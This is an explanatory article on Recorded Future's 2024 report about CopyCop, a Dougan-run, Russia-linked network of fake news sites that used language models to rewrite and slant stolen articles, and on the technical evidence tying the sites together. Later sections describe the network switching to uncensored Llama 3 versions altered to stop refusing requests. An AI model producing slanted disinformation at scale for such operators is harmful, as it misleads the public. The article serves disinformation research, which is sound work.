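# Recorded Future's May 2024 report on CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake news sites that rewrote articles with language models

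## What was known before the report, and what it set out to show

CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that posed as American, British and French outlets and filled their pages with real outlets' articles, reworded by an AI system. Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future, introduced the name on 9 May 2024 in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*. The report covered twelve linked web domains. Insikt Group tied them to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia, and judged that the network was probably run from Russia too. Some of the articles still contained the operators' instructions to the AI.

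Much of what the report described was already public. Five months earlier, two researchers at Clemson University had described the method in use on a single site, and journalists had since reported that more sites like it were appearing.

### Why a fake outlet needs real news

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public's views while hiding who is behind it. A story from an unknown source persuades hardly anyone, so operations usually make it appear to come from a more credible one. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, call this narrative laundering, after money laundering, and describe three stages. In placement, someone posts the false story, often as a video from an unknown account. In layering, the story moves through other accounts and small news sites that look more credible than its origin. In integration, trusted outlets and ordinary people pass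 it on without knowing where it started.

The title alludes to a Soviet precedent. In 1983 the KGB used an Indian newspaper it had set up some years earlier to plant a letter blaming the United States for the AIDS virus. A website is far cheaper to set up than a newspaper. It needs a ready-made template, a logo and enough articles to fill it, and the articles are the hard part to produce.

A site that carried nothing but scandals about Ukraine's president would look like propaganda, because readers who click around a news site expect new stories every few hours on subjects such as court cases, storms and Congress. DCWeekly, the fake Washington news site that Linvill and Warren studied, had published more than 40,000 stories by mid-November 2023, nearly all taken from other outlets. Linvill and Warren list twelve invented stories between late August and early December, or roughly one in 3,000.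 *Generative propaganda*, a later paper on the same site by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), describes the stolen news as a backdrop for the invented stories. Many of the rewritten articles also had a political slant of their own.

The network's later growth followed the same pattern. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) lists 35 American-themed sites registered on the same day in January 2025. By September, only six had carried an invented story or been mentioned on social media, while the other 29 had just republished news.

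A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that writes, rewrites and translates text according to an instruction, called a prompt. If an operator gives it an article and a prompt to rewrite the text, it returns a new article with the same facts in different sentences. The operator can also use the prompt to request another language, or a tone hostile to one political party. If a script fetches the originals and posts the results, no one running the site has to read either version.

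Until September 2023, DCWeekly copied articles without rewriting them. Anyone can catch a copied article by pasting a sentence into a search engine, and using find-and-replace to swap the outlet's name produces obvious errors. Linvill and Warren found stories that mentioned "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft", although Hoft founded The Gateway Pundit, the right-wing site from which DCWeekly had copied them.

### Dougan, DCWeekly and the yachts

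Dougan worked as a sheriff's deputy in Palm Beach County, Florida, from 2005 to 2008. He later ran a website that published complaints and confidential information about local officials. He fled to Russia in 2016 after the FBI searched his home. Florida prosecutors charged him with extortion and wiretapping in 2017. In Russia he went by BadVolf, and after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 he presented himself as an independent journalist covering the war from the Russian side in the Donbas.

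DCWeekly began operating in its current form in April 2021. Its "About Us" page falsely claimed that it had been a weekly paper for more than twenty years, and Linvill and Warren could not find any journalist who appeared genuine among its seventeen listed authors. The picture of "Jessica Devlin", the senior political correspondent, showed Judy Batalion, a bestselling author. Several pieces of evidence linked the site to Dougan, including an early registration record that named the domain's owner as "Mark Dugan". Linvill and Warren acknowledge that Kyle Ehmke, a threat intelligence researcher, had already pointed out such connections on Twitter.

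The best known of the twelve invented stories began in November 2023 with a YouTube video from an obscure account. In it, a supposed researcher claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had used two associates, the brothers Boris and Serhiy Shefir, to hide his purchase of two yachts worth $75 million. A site called The Islander ran the story on 21 November, followed by the Senegalese site Senenews on the 23rd and DCWeekly, whose headline mentioned American aid, on the 24th. On 27 November Clayton Morris, a co-host of the podcast *Redacted*, told listeners that their taxes were paying for the yachts. Linvill and Warren counted more than 40,000 English-language posts about the yachts within a month, and they call their counts extremely conservative.

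None of the yacht story was true. Swann (2024), in *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy yachts?*, found that the purchase papers used a name that a yacht brokers' association had dropped in 2008, and that both yachts were still for sale in February 2024. The Associated Press had already reported that the story was false on 4 December, less than a fortnight after DCWeekly's article. The story kept spreading anyway, and an Instagram account was still sharing Morris's segment in February. By then the story had also reached Congress. The historian Timothy Snyder (2024) told a House committee that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had spread it and that J.D. Vance, then a senator, had used it to justify opposing aid to Ukraine.

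Linvill and Warren concede that nobody can measure with confidence how much DCWeekly contributed to any of the stories. Two other sites published the yacht story first, and the social media post they reproduce as their example credits The Islander. The yacht affair is good evidence that laundering can work, but rather weaker evidence that it worked because of a fake American newspaper.

Clemson published its findings on 15 December 2023. The BBC, which had worked with the university's researchers, published an article on 20 December about how the yacht story had influenced the American debate over aid. In a related story, a supposed former Cartier employee described a $1.1 million shopping trip by Zelensky's wife in New York. The Italian news site Open traced the woman in the video to St Petersburg, where she was a student and managed a salon. This was one of the clearest signs of Russian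 involvement.

### The new titles, and Dougan's answer

The operation continued after the December report exposed it. Russian stories began to appear on another site, Clear Story News, and then on a string of new ones. On 7 March 2024 the New York Times, guided by the Clemson researchers, reported that other sites had joined DCWeekly. The newspaper counted at least five sites, including the New York News Daily, the Chicago Chronicle and the Miami Chronicle. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran a shortened version of the story as *Spate of mock news sites with Russian ties pop up in US*.

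The Miami Chronicle went online on 26 February 2024 and claimed to have delivered Florida's news since 1937. Within about a week it was promoting a "leaked" recording of Victoria Nuland, a senior American diplomat, which US officials called a crude fake. In April, Arron Williams of the fact-checking site Logically Facts compared several of the new sites and found the same articles with the same pictures. The Boston Times claimed to have been founded in 1972, but its domain dated from January 2024.

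The Times also said that the campaign appeared to involve remnants of the media empire of Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose "troll factory" had interfered in the 2016 American election. Insikt Group looked for such a link and reported only one sign of it, which was that the sites promoted the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that Prigozhin had once financed. This promotion is weak evidence that the sites were part of the foundation.

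Dougan replied to the Times on DCWeekly on 9 March. According to Recorded Future's summary, he said that he was an American citizen, that he owned the new domains, and that they were not part of a Russian influence operation. He thus conceded that he owned the domains, which researchers had been trying to prove from server records. Whom he was working for remained in dispute, and neither his citizenship nor his ownership of the domains settles that question.

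Hackers published files from his devices in November 2026. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that Yuri Khoroshevsky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running his fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Earlier press reports place Khoroshevsky in a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that the two were in touch by May 2022, when Khoroshevsky asked Dougan to post two links on his Telegram channel and Dougan did so at once. The payments predate the Miami Chronicle and the other titles of 2024, so they do not strictly refute Dougan's denial about the new sites, but they make it very hard to believe.

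### What Insikt Group claimed, and what it owed to Clemson

Recorded Future sells threat intelligence to companies and governments, more than 1,700 of them by its own count in 2024. Two of the report's four recommendations are to use the company's products, one for tracking CopyCop's stories and one for catching websites that imitate a client's brand. This is a reason to be careful with the report's forecasts about AI propaganda, since a growing threat would bring the company more business. This interest matters less for the findings about domains and articles, because the report lists the addresses and links to archived copies, which others can check.

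The report found that the network used LLMs to plagiarise, translate and slant articles from Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, and Russian media. It had uploaded more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, not counting DCWeekly's, and Insikt judged that part of the process was automated. It wrote mostly for readers in the United States, Britain and France, attacking support for Ukraine and, in the United States, favouring Republicans. It also published a smaller number of targeted stories by human writers, which had begun to attract attention. Doppelgänger and Portal Kombat, two Russian influence networks already known to researchers, helped spread them.

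Researchers at Clemson had already discovered most of the method. Linvill and Warren had shown that DCWeekly rewrote articles with an LLM, quoted leftover prompt text that revealed the intended slant, and traced the site to Dougan. Clemson's researchers had also linked DCWeekly to the first new titles, as the Times reported. Insikt mainly added breadth: the British and French sites, the article counts, prompts aimed at French politics, a server in Russia, and the help from other Russian networks. These additions matter because a dozen sites in two languages with outside promoters are harder to explain as one man's hobby than a single website is.

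The report is inconsistent about who identified CopyCop. Its background section describes the network as "originally identified by Clemson researchers", but its opening sentence says Insikt Group identified it in early March 2024. Recorded Future's short web page presenting the report repeats the second account and does not mention Clemson.

### How sure "very likely" is

Analysts rarely have proof of who runs an operation, so they express their judgement, called an attribution, in fixed terms of likelihood. The May 2024 report does not explain its terms, but Recorded Future stated in 2025 that its wording follows Intelligence Community Directive 203, an American government standard from 2015. In that directive, "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99 per cent. The directive treats confidence separately, based on the quality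 of the sources, so an analyst can call something very likely with only moderate confidence. Insikt's attribution of CopyCop gives a likelihood but no confidence level.

The report's claims differ a good deal in strength on that scale. Insikt was almost certain that the twelve sites had the same owners. The report gives two different likelihoods that they operated from Russia, "likely" in the summary and "very likely" in the attribution section, and doesn't explain the difference. The summary also calls the network "likely aligned" with the Russian government, while the attribution section drops the "likely". Alignment is a modest claim either way, because a site can serve Moscow's aims without taking orders from it.

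Insikt saw only a "realistic possibility" that the Russian state provided strategy, support or oversight. That phrase is not on the American scale, but British government analysts use it for a chance of roughly 40 to 50 per cent. If Insikt meant the same, it thought state involvement slightly less likely than not, or at least declined to assert it. News reports of a "Russian operation" could easily leave out that distinction.

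### CopyCop and Storm-1516

Later publications often call CopyCop "Storm-1516", a name from Microsoft, which labels newly noticed threat groups with "Storm" and a number. By 2025, Recorded Future treated the two names as equivalent. The SGDSN, the French government's secretariat for defence and national security, uses Storm-1516 for the operation as a whole. Hock describes Dougan as the operation's architect.

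The names are clearer if CopyCop means the websites and Storm-1516 means the wider operation that invents stories, films false witnesses and gets influencers to share the results. Recorded Future equates the names, but even it says that the targeted stories probably came from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and only in some instances from Dougan himself. A Storm-1516 video's millions of views are therefore weak evidence of how many people read a rewritten article on the Miami Chronicle.

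## How articles were rewritten, and how leftover prompts gave it away

On 16 March 2024 the Miami Chronicle, a fake Florida newspaper, published an article claiming that NATO's weapons were outdated and doing little to help Ukraine. The headline credited the claim to The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine. But the operators had taken the text from Gazeta.ru, a pro-Kremlin Russian news site that had published its own item on the claim the same day, and turned it from Russian into English.

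The article ended with a note that the translated summary "has been done in a conservative tone, as requested by the user", meaning the person who typed the chatbot's instructions. The picture also gave away the copying, since Recorded Future found it on Gazeta.ru with the original article. Insikt Group had first noticed the copying because some image files on the Boston Times had Cyrillic names that matched the titles of Gazeta.ru articles.

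### From source article to invented byline

Until September 2023, DCWeekly mostly copied articles from sites that already had the politics it wanted, such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Wack and colleagues date its switch to AI rewriting to 20 September. After that, it drew largely on Fox News and Russian state media, and the newer sites also copied from other outlets, including French ones. An operator who can use a language model to slant and translate articles doesn't need sources with the right politics or language.

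DCWeekly also used a model to score articles, and some were published with the score and an explanation still attached. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the IRS, the American tax agency, scored 75 because it might affect public trust in government. An article about a threat to police officers also scored 75, although according to the explanation it "may not have global implications". Wack and colleagues presume that the scores were used to help decide what to publish. That is reasonable, but the leaked scores all come from published articles, so outsiders can't tell what rejected articles scored or whether there was a cut-off.

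The operators, or a script, then took the text and picture, and gave the text to the model with a prompt. Insikt thinks they probably kept a separate prompt for each source. The result went into WordPress, a common program for running websites, under an invented journalist's name. Even DCWeekly's March 2024 rebuttal to the New York Times carried the byline of the fictitious Jessica Devlin. The New York Times' *Once a Sheriff's Deputy in Florida, Now a Source of Disinformation* (2024) says the rebuttal's stilted style suggested AI.

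The same rewritten story could then go to several sites, such as the Boston Times and Great British Geopolitics.

### What the leftover text shows

Leftover prompt text is any part of the exchange between operator and model that is published in the article by mistake. The most incriminating kind is the instruction itself. On Great British Geopolitics, Recorded Future found more than 90 articles containing a prompt to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and to side with working-class French citizens. All of these articles came from La Croix or TV5Monde, which suggests that the operators applied the prompt to everything from those two outlets, whatever the topic. The process was probably automated, since someone pasting in that many articles by hand would surely have noticed the prompt.

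The prompt also makes clear that "conservative tone" meant a political position. From the Miami Chronicle's note alone, the phrase could have been a request for cautious wording.

Another leftover was a model's description of its instructions, which called for a cynical tone toward the American government, NATO and American politicians. Republicans, Donald Trump, Ron DeSantis, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Russia were to be presented favorably, and Democrats, Joe Biden, the war in Ukraine, big corporations and drug companies were to be presented unfavorably. Big corporations and drug companies seem to have been included more to please American readers who distrust the establishment in general than because they worry Moscow.

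Very similar wording had appeared on DCWeekly in 2023. Wack and colleagues quote one note on the site about "a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians", and another about favouring Republicans and Trump over Democrats and Biden. The operators had probably kept the same prompt or edited it lightly.

Leftover disclaimers prove less than leftover prompts. An article on the New York News Daily contained the phrase "an AI language model", which shows that a model produced the text but not what it had been asked to do. Insikt thought that someone had probably copied such paragraphs by hand straight from a chatbot's window. The 90 repeated prompts imply a script, so the operators may well have used both methods.

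Researchers identify Dougan's sites partly by prompts left in the copy and error messages at the ends of articles, according to a news article reprinted in the AI Incident Database.

The leftover prompts prove the method and the intent, but they are a poor guide to how much of the output was AI-written, since they appeared in only ninety of 19,000 articles, about 0.5 per cent. Estimating that share requires a test that works on articles without leftover prompts. Clemson's researchers had one for DCWeekly. After the switch, searching for snippets of its stories found nothing, although the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story published elsewhere that day. Insikt reports no such test for the newer sites. It seems very likely that they rewrote most of their articles too, but that inference rests on their resemblance to DCWeekly.

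### 19,000 articles, at one an hour

The report gives a total of over 19,000 articles by March 2024, excluding DCWeekly, but no starting date or breakdown by site. Some stories appeared on more than one site, so the number of distinct stories must be lower.

The evidence for automation comes partly from posting times. Insikt found that most of the sites had similar daily posting patterns, and that each seemed to upload automatically every 60 minutes. This alone shows only that posts were published on a timer, since WordPress lets anyone schedule posts in advance, including ones written by a person. The repeated anti-Macron prompt is better evidence that nobody was reading the text before it was published.

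The hourly schedule and the total are hard to reconcile. Appendix B of the report gives registration dates for nine of the sites. The table below assumes that each of these sites published one article an hour from its earliest 2024 registration date until the end of March.

| Site | Earliest date | Days to 31 March | Articles at one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Times | 19 January | 73 | 1,752 |
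| Infos Indépendants | 27 January | 65 | 1,560 |
| Great British Geopolitics | 21 February | 40 | 960 |
| London Chronicle | 21 February | 40 | 960 |
| British Chronicle | 22 February | 39 | 936 |
| Miami Chronicle | 26 February | 35 | 840 |
| San Francisco Chronicle (fake) | 17 March | 15 | 360 |
| Chicago Crier | 20 March | 12 | 288 |
| London Crier | 23 March | 9 | 216 |
| Total | | 328 | 7,872 |

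That is well under half of 19,000. Clear Story News is missing from the appendix, but at one article an hour it would have needed more than fifteen months to publish the other 11,000. The simplest explanation is that each hourly upload contained several articles. Spread over 328 site-days, 19,000 articles come to 58 a day, or two to three an hour, which is quite plausible given that DCWeekly averaged about 94 a day between April and November 2023. The total may also include unlisted sites such as the New York News Daily, which Insikt discusses as part of the network but leaves out of the domain tables.

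The body of the report gives 21 February 2023 as the registration date of the three British sites, a year earlier than the appendix does. The earlier date is probably a misprint, but if it were correct, those three sites could easily have produced 19,000 articles between them. A breakdown of articles by site would have removed the doubt.

All 90 articles were on Great British Geopolitics, which had existed for only 40 days by the end of March. They would be roughly 4 or 9 per cent of its output by then, depending on whether it published 58 or 24 articles a day. Either share is well above the 0.5 per cent, and it gave the site's readers a fair chance of coming across the prompt.

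### Whose model wrote them

Recorded Future thought it very likely that the operators used OpenAI's models. It mentions many markers of this but describes few of them. The strongest evidence it gives is a DCWeekly article from the first day of AI rewriting, which contained the line "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model", followed by a disclaimer on behalf of Fox News.

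Wack and colleagues treat this as direct evidence, which is slightly too strong. A model generates sentences about itself as it does any others, and can get its own name wrong. By September 2023 ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "GPT-3" was imprecise at best. Some models from other developers, trained partly on ChatGPT's output, also generated text naming OpenAI as their developer.

The New York Times named ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 3 among Dougan's tools but did not give its evidence. The article includes no comment from OpenAI, whose account records could have settled the question. OpenAI is still the most likely supplier for this period, because the line on DCWeekly mentions it and no evidence from the time points to another.

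The network later changed models. In September 2025 Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was probably using its own servers to run uncensored versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Uncensored versions have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Much of the evidence came from Dougan. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025 he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He mentioned an uncensored Llama and said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to train it on. In an interview with French television he showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on your own computer.

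The evidence for the exact version of the model is weaker. Insikt proposed Dolphin and Lexi as candidates, largely because they were the most popular uncensored versions. Both have a knowledge cut-off of March 2023, but a model's leaked reply gave its cut-off as January 2023.

Drawing on documents obtained by a European intelligence service, Belton (2024) reported in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* that a GRU officer had funded Dougan. Recorded Future cites her reporting and the US Treasury for the claim that the GRU paid for the LLM servers.

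This is consistent with the earlier judgement about OpenAI. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, so CopyCop can't have used it for any of the 19,000 articles uploaded by March.

Because the network ran its own models, no company could close its account, but it kept making mistakes. In February 2025 the Bayou City News published a model's confused reply to a request for a rewrite in JSON, a format that lets software pick out the parts of a text, such as headline and body. The request for JSON is better evidence of automation than the hourly posting, because a person pasting text into a website has no use for that format. Insikt suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain some of the errors.

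In June 2025, Silver City News ended an "exclusive" about a coming Russian attack on Ukraine with a note about what "this rewrite" aimed to do. The May 2024 report had described the network's targeted stories as the work of human writers, but a language model had rewritten at least this one.

### A larger sample of leaks

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, give the fullest account of leftover text so far. They collected 2,646 French articles published on 84 of the network's sites between December 2024 and December 2025, and used a language model to search them for leftover text. It found some on 50 of the sites. 115 articles contained a model's comments on its instructions or its source. In 81, the model had adopted a persona, typically an expert with decades of experience. Stray English appeared in 42.

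Together these make up 9 per cent of the articles, with the comments alone accounting for about 4 per cent. The persona cases come mainly from one site. The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. One example of stray English, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is the stock wording of a WordPress newsletter box and may not come from a language model. The paper calls its figures approximate because nobody checked the search against human judgements.

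In the report's most striking example, an article about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell opens with a language model's account of how it had carried out ten instructions. The model had to extract the source article, rewrite it in French, change it while keeping its essence, and leave out any mention of other media. It also had to condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, bring up France's economic problems if the source did, and speak well of Vladimir Putin. The tenth instruction was not to write about people the source hadn't mentioned, which is hard to reconcile with condemning Macron and praising Putin in a story about Epstein.

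According to the model's leftover note, the article met nearly every requirement. The article does praise Putin's clear-sighted vision, but it never mentions Macron. In the note, the phrase "we firmly oppose" is given as proof that the article condemns him, but the phrase actually refers to conspiracy theories. Leftover notes are therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted, but they don't reliably describe the articles.

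Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators applied one fixed set of instructions across the sites. The full checklist appears in only one article, so this is a stretch, though the shorter comments lend it some support. One is a note that the original article does not mention Macron, which would be strange to add unless the prompt demanded an attack on him regardless. The researchers also compare the collection with 2,385 articles from the French press. Quoted sentences made up 11 per cent of the average CopyCop article and 32 per cent of the average press article, as one might expect if the model had to leave out other media. But, as the researchers acknowledge, the two collections also differ in authors, outlets and purpose, and any of these could contribute to the gap.

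The study then tested Insikt's claim about Llama 3. The test assumes that a model asked to rewrite a text will change less of it if an AI wrote it than if a person did. For an original $t_1$ and its rewrite $t_2$, the similarity score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{lev}(t_1, t_2)}{\max(|t_1|, |t_2|)}$$

where lev is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and the bars denote length. Identical texts score 1. If a Llama 3 model wrote the CopyCop articles, Llama 3 models should change them less than they change the press articles.

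All three Llama 3 models showed the expected difference between the collections. So did Mistral and Zephyr, two related models that nobody suspected, and the gap was widest for Mistral. Google's Gemma showed the reverse, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. The paper presents this as support for the use of Llama 3 and a hint that the operators may also have used Mistral's models. A more cautious interpretation is that the test can't distinguish the two families. The difference between the collections was also small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. Because the seven models included none of OpenAI's, the test can't show whether the network still used them.

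### The program on Dougan's computer

The files that hackers published in November 2026 include a simulation of a program that Dougan had developed to mass-produce articles with AI, according to *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), an investigation by the German newsroom CORRECTIV. CORRECTIV received the material from an anonymous source, who said it was incomplete. The newsroom checked samples against other data, and one person whose email was in the files confirmed having sent it to Dougan. *Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026) adds that Dougan confirmed the leak's authenticity to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability.

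According to Wannenmacher's summary of CORRECTIV's findings, the program filled more than 40 websites with thousands of articles. The websites included supposed American local papers and sites in other languages. The program had a built-in instruction to write from a pro-Russian perspective. The leftover prompts had also suggested that the slant was set in the software rather than chosen by an editor for each story.

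NewsGuard also found a chat in which Dougan told Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that he was producing 43,000 articles a month. He had reasons to exaggerate, but the number isn't absurd. Across 40 sites, it would be about 36 articles per site per day, fewer than the 58 that the 2024 figures imply.

The program served more than three times as many sites as the number of domains listed in the May 2024 report, so the copy in the files is probably a later version. Dougan may have used an early version that spring, or a few simpler scripts and a chatbot. The 90 repeated prompts on Great British Geopolitics are consistent with either.

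## The sites, their themes and the evidence linking them to Dougan and Russia

Insikt Group had to examine the servers and software behind the sites to connect them to one another, and then to Dougan and Russia, because leftover prompts don't identify who wrote them. The report comes close to proving that one operator ran the sites and makes a good case that the operator was Dougan, but it has little direct evidence that the Russian state was involved. Most of that evidence came out later.

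### The sites and what they published

Recorded Future sorted the sites into an American group, a British group and a group labelled "France / General". The American sites were DCWeekly, the Miami Chronicle, the Boston Times, the Chicago Crier and an imitation San Francisco Chronicle. The British ones were the British Chronicle, the London Chronicle, the London Crier, Great British Geopolitics and a fake BBC site. The third group contained Infos Indépendants, which published in French, and Clear Story News.

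The report's lists of these sites differ. The main table has twelve entries, including the fake BBC site. The list of sites on the network's visitor counter also has twelve, but it includes a discussion forum called XposedEm instead of the fake BBC site. Appendix A lists fourteen domains because it includes both and gives the London Crier's two addresses separately. That makes thirteen distinct sites, eleven of which posed as ordinary news outlets. The main table also spells the addresses of Infos Indépendants and the London Chronicle differently from the appendices, so a blocklist built from the table would probably have missed both.

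Articles about the war in Ukraine relied heavily on Russian sources. More than 300 articles on the New York News Daily alone cited the state news agencies RIA Novosti or TASS. Articles about Gaza accused Israel of war crimes and dwelt on tensions between the American and Israeli governments. The sites also ran articles for American readers on slavery reparations, gun control and immigration, along with election coverage that attacked Democrats and followed Republican strategy.

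The British material called Rishi Sunak's government "authoritarian" and claimed that it had "criminalized" Islam and that Britain planned a buffer zone of NATO countries around Ukraine. Articles about France, in French on Infos Indépendants and in English elsewhere, attacked President Macron's tougher language towards Russia and warned against military escalation. One of these articles linked to a fake military recruitment site that French officials had tied to Russian influence operations.

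These positions aren't politically consistent. A newspaper for American conservatives would not normally accuse Israel of war crimes, and most British readers who worry about the treatment of Muslims don't want Donald Trump back. The articles share a hostility to governments that were arming Ukraine, which fits Insikt's view of the network's purpose. Some of the slant may have come from the original articles, though. The network copied Al Jazeera, among other outlets, and the report doesn't identify the source of the Gaza articles. It counts how often the sites mentioned each country but only gives examples of the slant, so the share of the 19,000 articles that carried these themes is unknown.

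### How Insikt tied the sites together

A TLS certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the right site and set up an encrypted connection. One certificate can cover several domains, and whoever requests it normally has to prove control of all of them, so a shared certificate suggests a shared operator. Hosting companies sometimes put unrelated customers on the same certificate, but Insikt lists no unrelated domains on the three certificates it found.

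One of the certificates covered DCWeekly, Clear Story News and an address on a technical domain called Falconeye. Another covered the Boston Times, the Chicago Crier and the fake San Francisco Chronicle, and another covered three of the British titles. No certificate covered both American and British titles, so the certificates alone would leave three separate clusters. Falconeye links these clusters because a second Falconeye address redirected visitors to the Boston Times and shared a server with the British Chronicle.

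That server was in Moscow, at an internet address belonging to the city's telephone company. Most of the sites used Cloudflare, a service that handles traffic between a website and its visitors and hides the site's server, but Insikt identified this one as the server behind the British Chronicle. The server displayed the page title "The Boston Times" and had earlier used the name of the fake BBC site. From 4 April 2024 it also ran the XposedEm forum. In the attribution section, Insikt places "several" domains on Russian infrastructure, but in the technical section it reports identifying the server behind one of the twelve, so "several" is accurate only if it includes the server's earlier and later uses.

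The best evidence comes from Matomo, a free program that counts visitors to websites. The owner of a Matomo counter registers each site, and the program gives it a number. Whenever someone visits a page, a script on the page sends that number to the counter. The Miami Chronicle's pages, for example, reported to a counter on Falconeye as site 3.

Insikt sent the counter requests with different site numbers. The counter returned code 204 (success, with nothing to send back) for valid numbers and code 400 (bad request) for invalid ones. Numbers 1 to 12 were valid, so the counter had twelve registered sites in April 2024. Insikt then matched site names to numbers by reading the requests that each site's own pages sent.

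The sites' separate tracking numbers are better evidence of a link than shared code would be. Anyone can copy the Miami Chronicle's pages, including the tracking script, but the copy would also report as site 3. Someone with control of the counter must have registered each of the twelve sites for them to have different numbers.

The table shows which links connect each site to the others. The letters stand for the three shared certificates.

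| Site | Matomo number | Certificate | Moscow server |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly | 1 | A | |
| Clear Story News | 2 | A | |
| Miami Chronicle | 3 | | |
| Infos Indépendants | 4 | | |
| British Chronicle | 5 | C | Yes |
| London Chronicle | 6 | C | |
| Great British Geopolitics | 7 | C | |
| San Francisco Chronicle (fake) | 8 | B | |
| Boston Times | 9 | B | Page title |
| Chicago Crier | 10 | B | |
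| London Crier | 11 | | |
| XposedEm | 12 | | From April 2024 |
| Fake BBC site | | | Earlier name |

Apart from the counter, only similar articles, designs and invented journalists link the Miami Chronicle, Infos Indépendants and the London Crier to the other sites, and an imitator could copy all of these. The New York News Daily is included in the network because of Clemson's work, not because of any of these links.

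Insikt was "almost certain" that the sites had the same operators, and the evidence justifies that. The program in the hacked files also supports this conclusion. Dougan used it to run 45 fake news sites, according to Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which summarises a column by Justin Ling of the Toronto Star.

### From the sites to Dougan

The main evidence linking the network to Dougan is DCWeekly, which Clemson had already traced to him and which was site 1 on the counter. His own projects were also on the network's equipment. Around 31 March 2024, the Falconeye address that had led to the Boston Times began to lead to Video Vista, a video-sharing site with Dougan's YouTube videos, pirated films and material in Russian. The XposedEm forum, which was advertised as immune to American subpoenas and the FBI, had three users, one of whom went by Dougan's usual handle, BadVolf.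 An impostor could have signed up under that name, but that wouldn't explain why the forum was on the network's server.

The fake BBC site suggests a personal motive. In December 2023, the BBC journalist Mike Wendling reported on Dougan and DCWeekly. An archived copy of the fake site from 13 January 2024 shows an invented article smearing Wendling, laid out in the BBC's style. The Russian government had little to gain from this, but Dougan had a history of using fake websites against people he disliked, including his former employers in Florida. The same thing happened in March 2025. Recorded Future found that the network had registered a site called "News Guard Parody" after NewsGuard named Dougan its "2024 Disinformer of the Year".

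Later research strengthened the link to Dougan and Russia. In 2025 Recorded Future reported that Clear Story News had used a server in Russia that almost certainly also hosted several of Dougan's personal projects. NewsGuard's *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* attributes 167 Russian disinformation sites to his operation. NewsGuard isn't neutral, since it also holds Dougan responsible for threats against its co-chief executive and his family, but it identified him separately. Its count suggests that Insikt's twelve domains were either a small part of the network or an early stage of it.

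Dougan's statements about the sites contradict each other. According to Recorded Future, he said in March 2024 that he owned the new domains. In October he told the Washington Post that he was not behind sites such as DCWeekly. The Post's article, which the Sun Journal in Maine reprinted in full, also quotes him as saying that "hypothetically, if they were my sites", he would merely be fighting fire with fire. The earlier statement is more believable because it was against his interest and agrees with the technical evidence.

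### What Insikt had on the Russian state

Insikt organised its argument with a framework from NATO StratCom, a research centre that studies propaganda, which divides evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual.

The main technical evidence is the server in Moscow. It supports the attribution section's judgment that the network was "very likely" operated from Russia better than the summary's "likely". It is weak evidence of state involvement, because Dougan lived in Moscow and could be expected to keep a server there whoever he worked for. Insikt also compares the network's use of Matomo with Doppelgänger's use of Keitaro, a different traffic-tracking program, and suggests that Russian operators were moving away from Western services such as Google Analytics, which sanctions make hard to use. But anyone running fake newspapers has a good reason to keep visitor records away from Google,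 and many ordinary websites use Matomo.

The behavioural evidence is that CopyCop and Russia-linked organisations promoted each other. CopyCop sites promoted InfoRos, a supposed news agency that Insikt thought a GRU unit very likely ran, and the foundation that Prigozhin had once financed. In turn, the Russian Foreign Ministry's journal *International Affairs* and sites tied to Portal Kombat spread a false Boston Times story about cocaine and Zelensky's visit to Argentina. Russia's embassy in South Africa, and reportedly accounts tied to Doppelgänger, shared a false London Crier story that Zelensky had bought a former home of King Charles.

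The promotion shows that Russian propagandists found the sites useful, but not that they had any say in running them. An embassy can share any story that suits it without needing permission, and Portal Kombat's sites mostly repost material from other pro-Russian sources. The Doppelgänger accounts are somewhat better evidence of involvement, since a covert network has to choose what to promote, but its operators could have found the London Crier story themselves.

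As contextual evidence, Insikt points out that Dougan had acted in Russia's interests since at least 2016, that the sites' themes matched Russian aims, and that they appeared during a wider Russian campaign. All of this would also be true if Dougan were a volunteer. Insikt adds that researchers at Clemson, journalists and American officials had reached similar conclusions. But Insikt's investigation started from Clemson's findings, so the agreement is only partly independent.

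The report called state support a "realistic possibility", which was about right given what it had found. A stronger claim would have turned out to be correct, but the report had no evidence of a payment, instruction or meeting to support one.

### The Post's documents, and the sanctions that followed

Belton's October 2024 article in the Washington Post reported payments, instructions and meetings. It drew on more than 150 Russian documents, mostly dating from March 2021 to August 2024. A European intelligence service had shared them with the newspaper to show the extent of Russian interference, so it presumably picked the ones that showed it best. Belton doesn't explain how the Post checked them.

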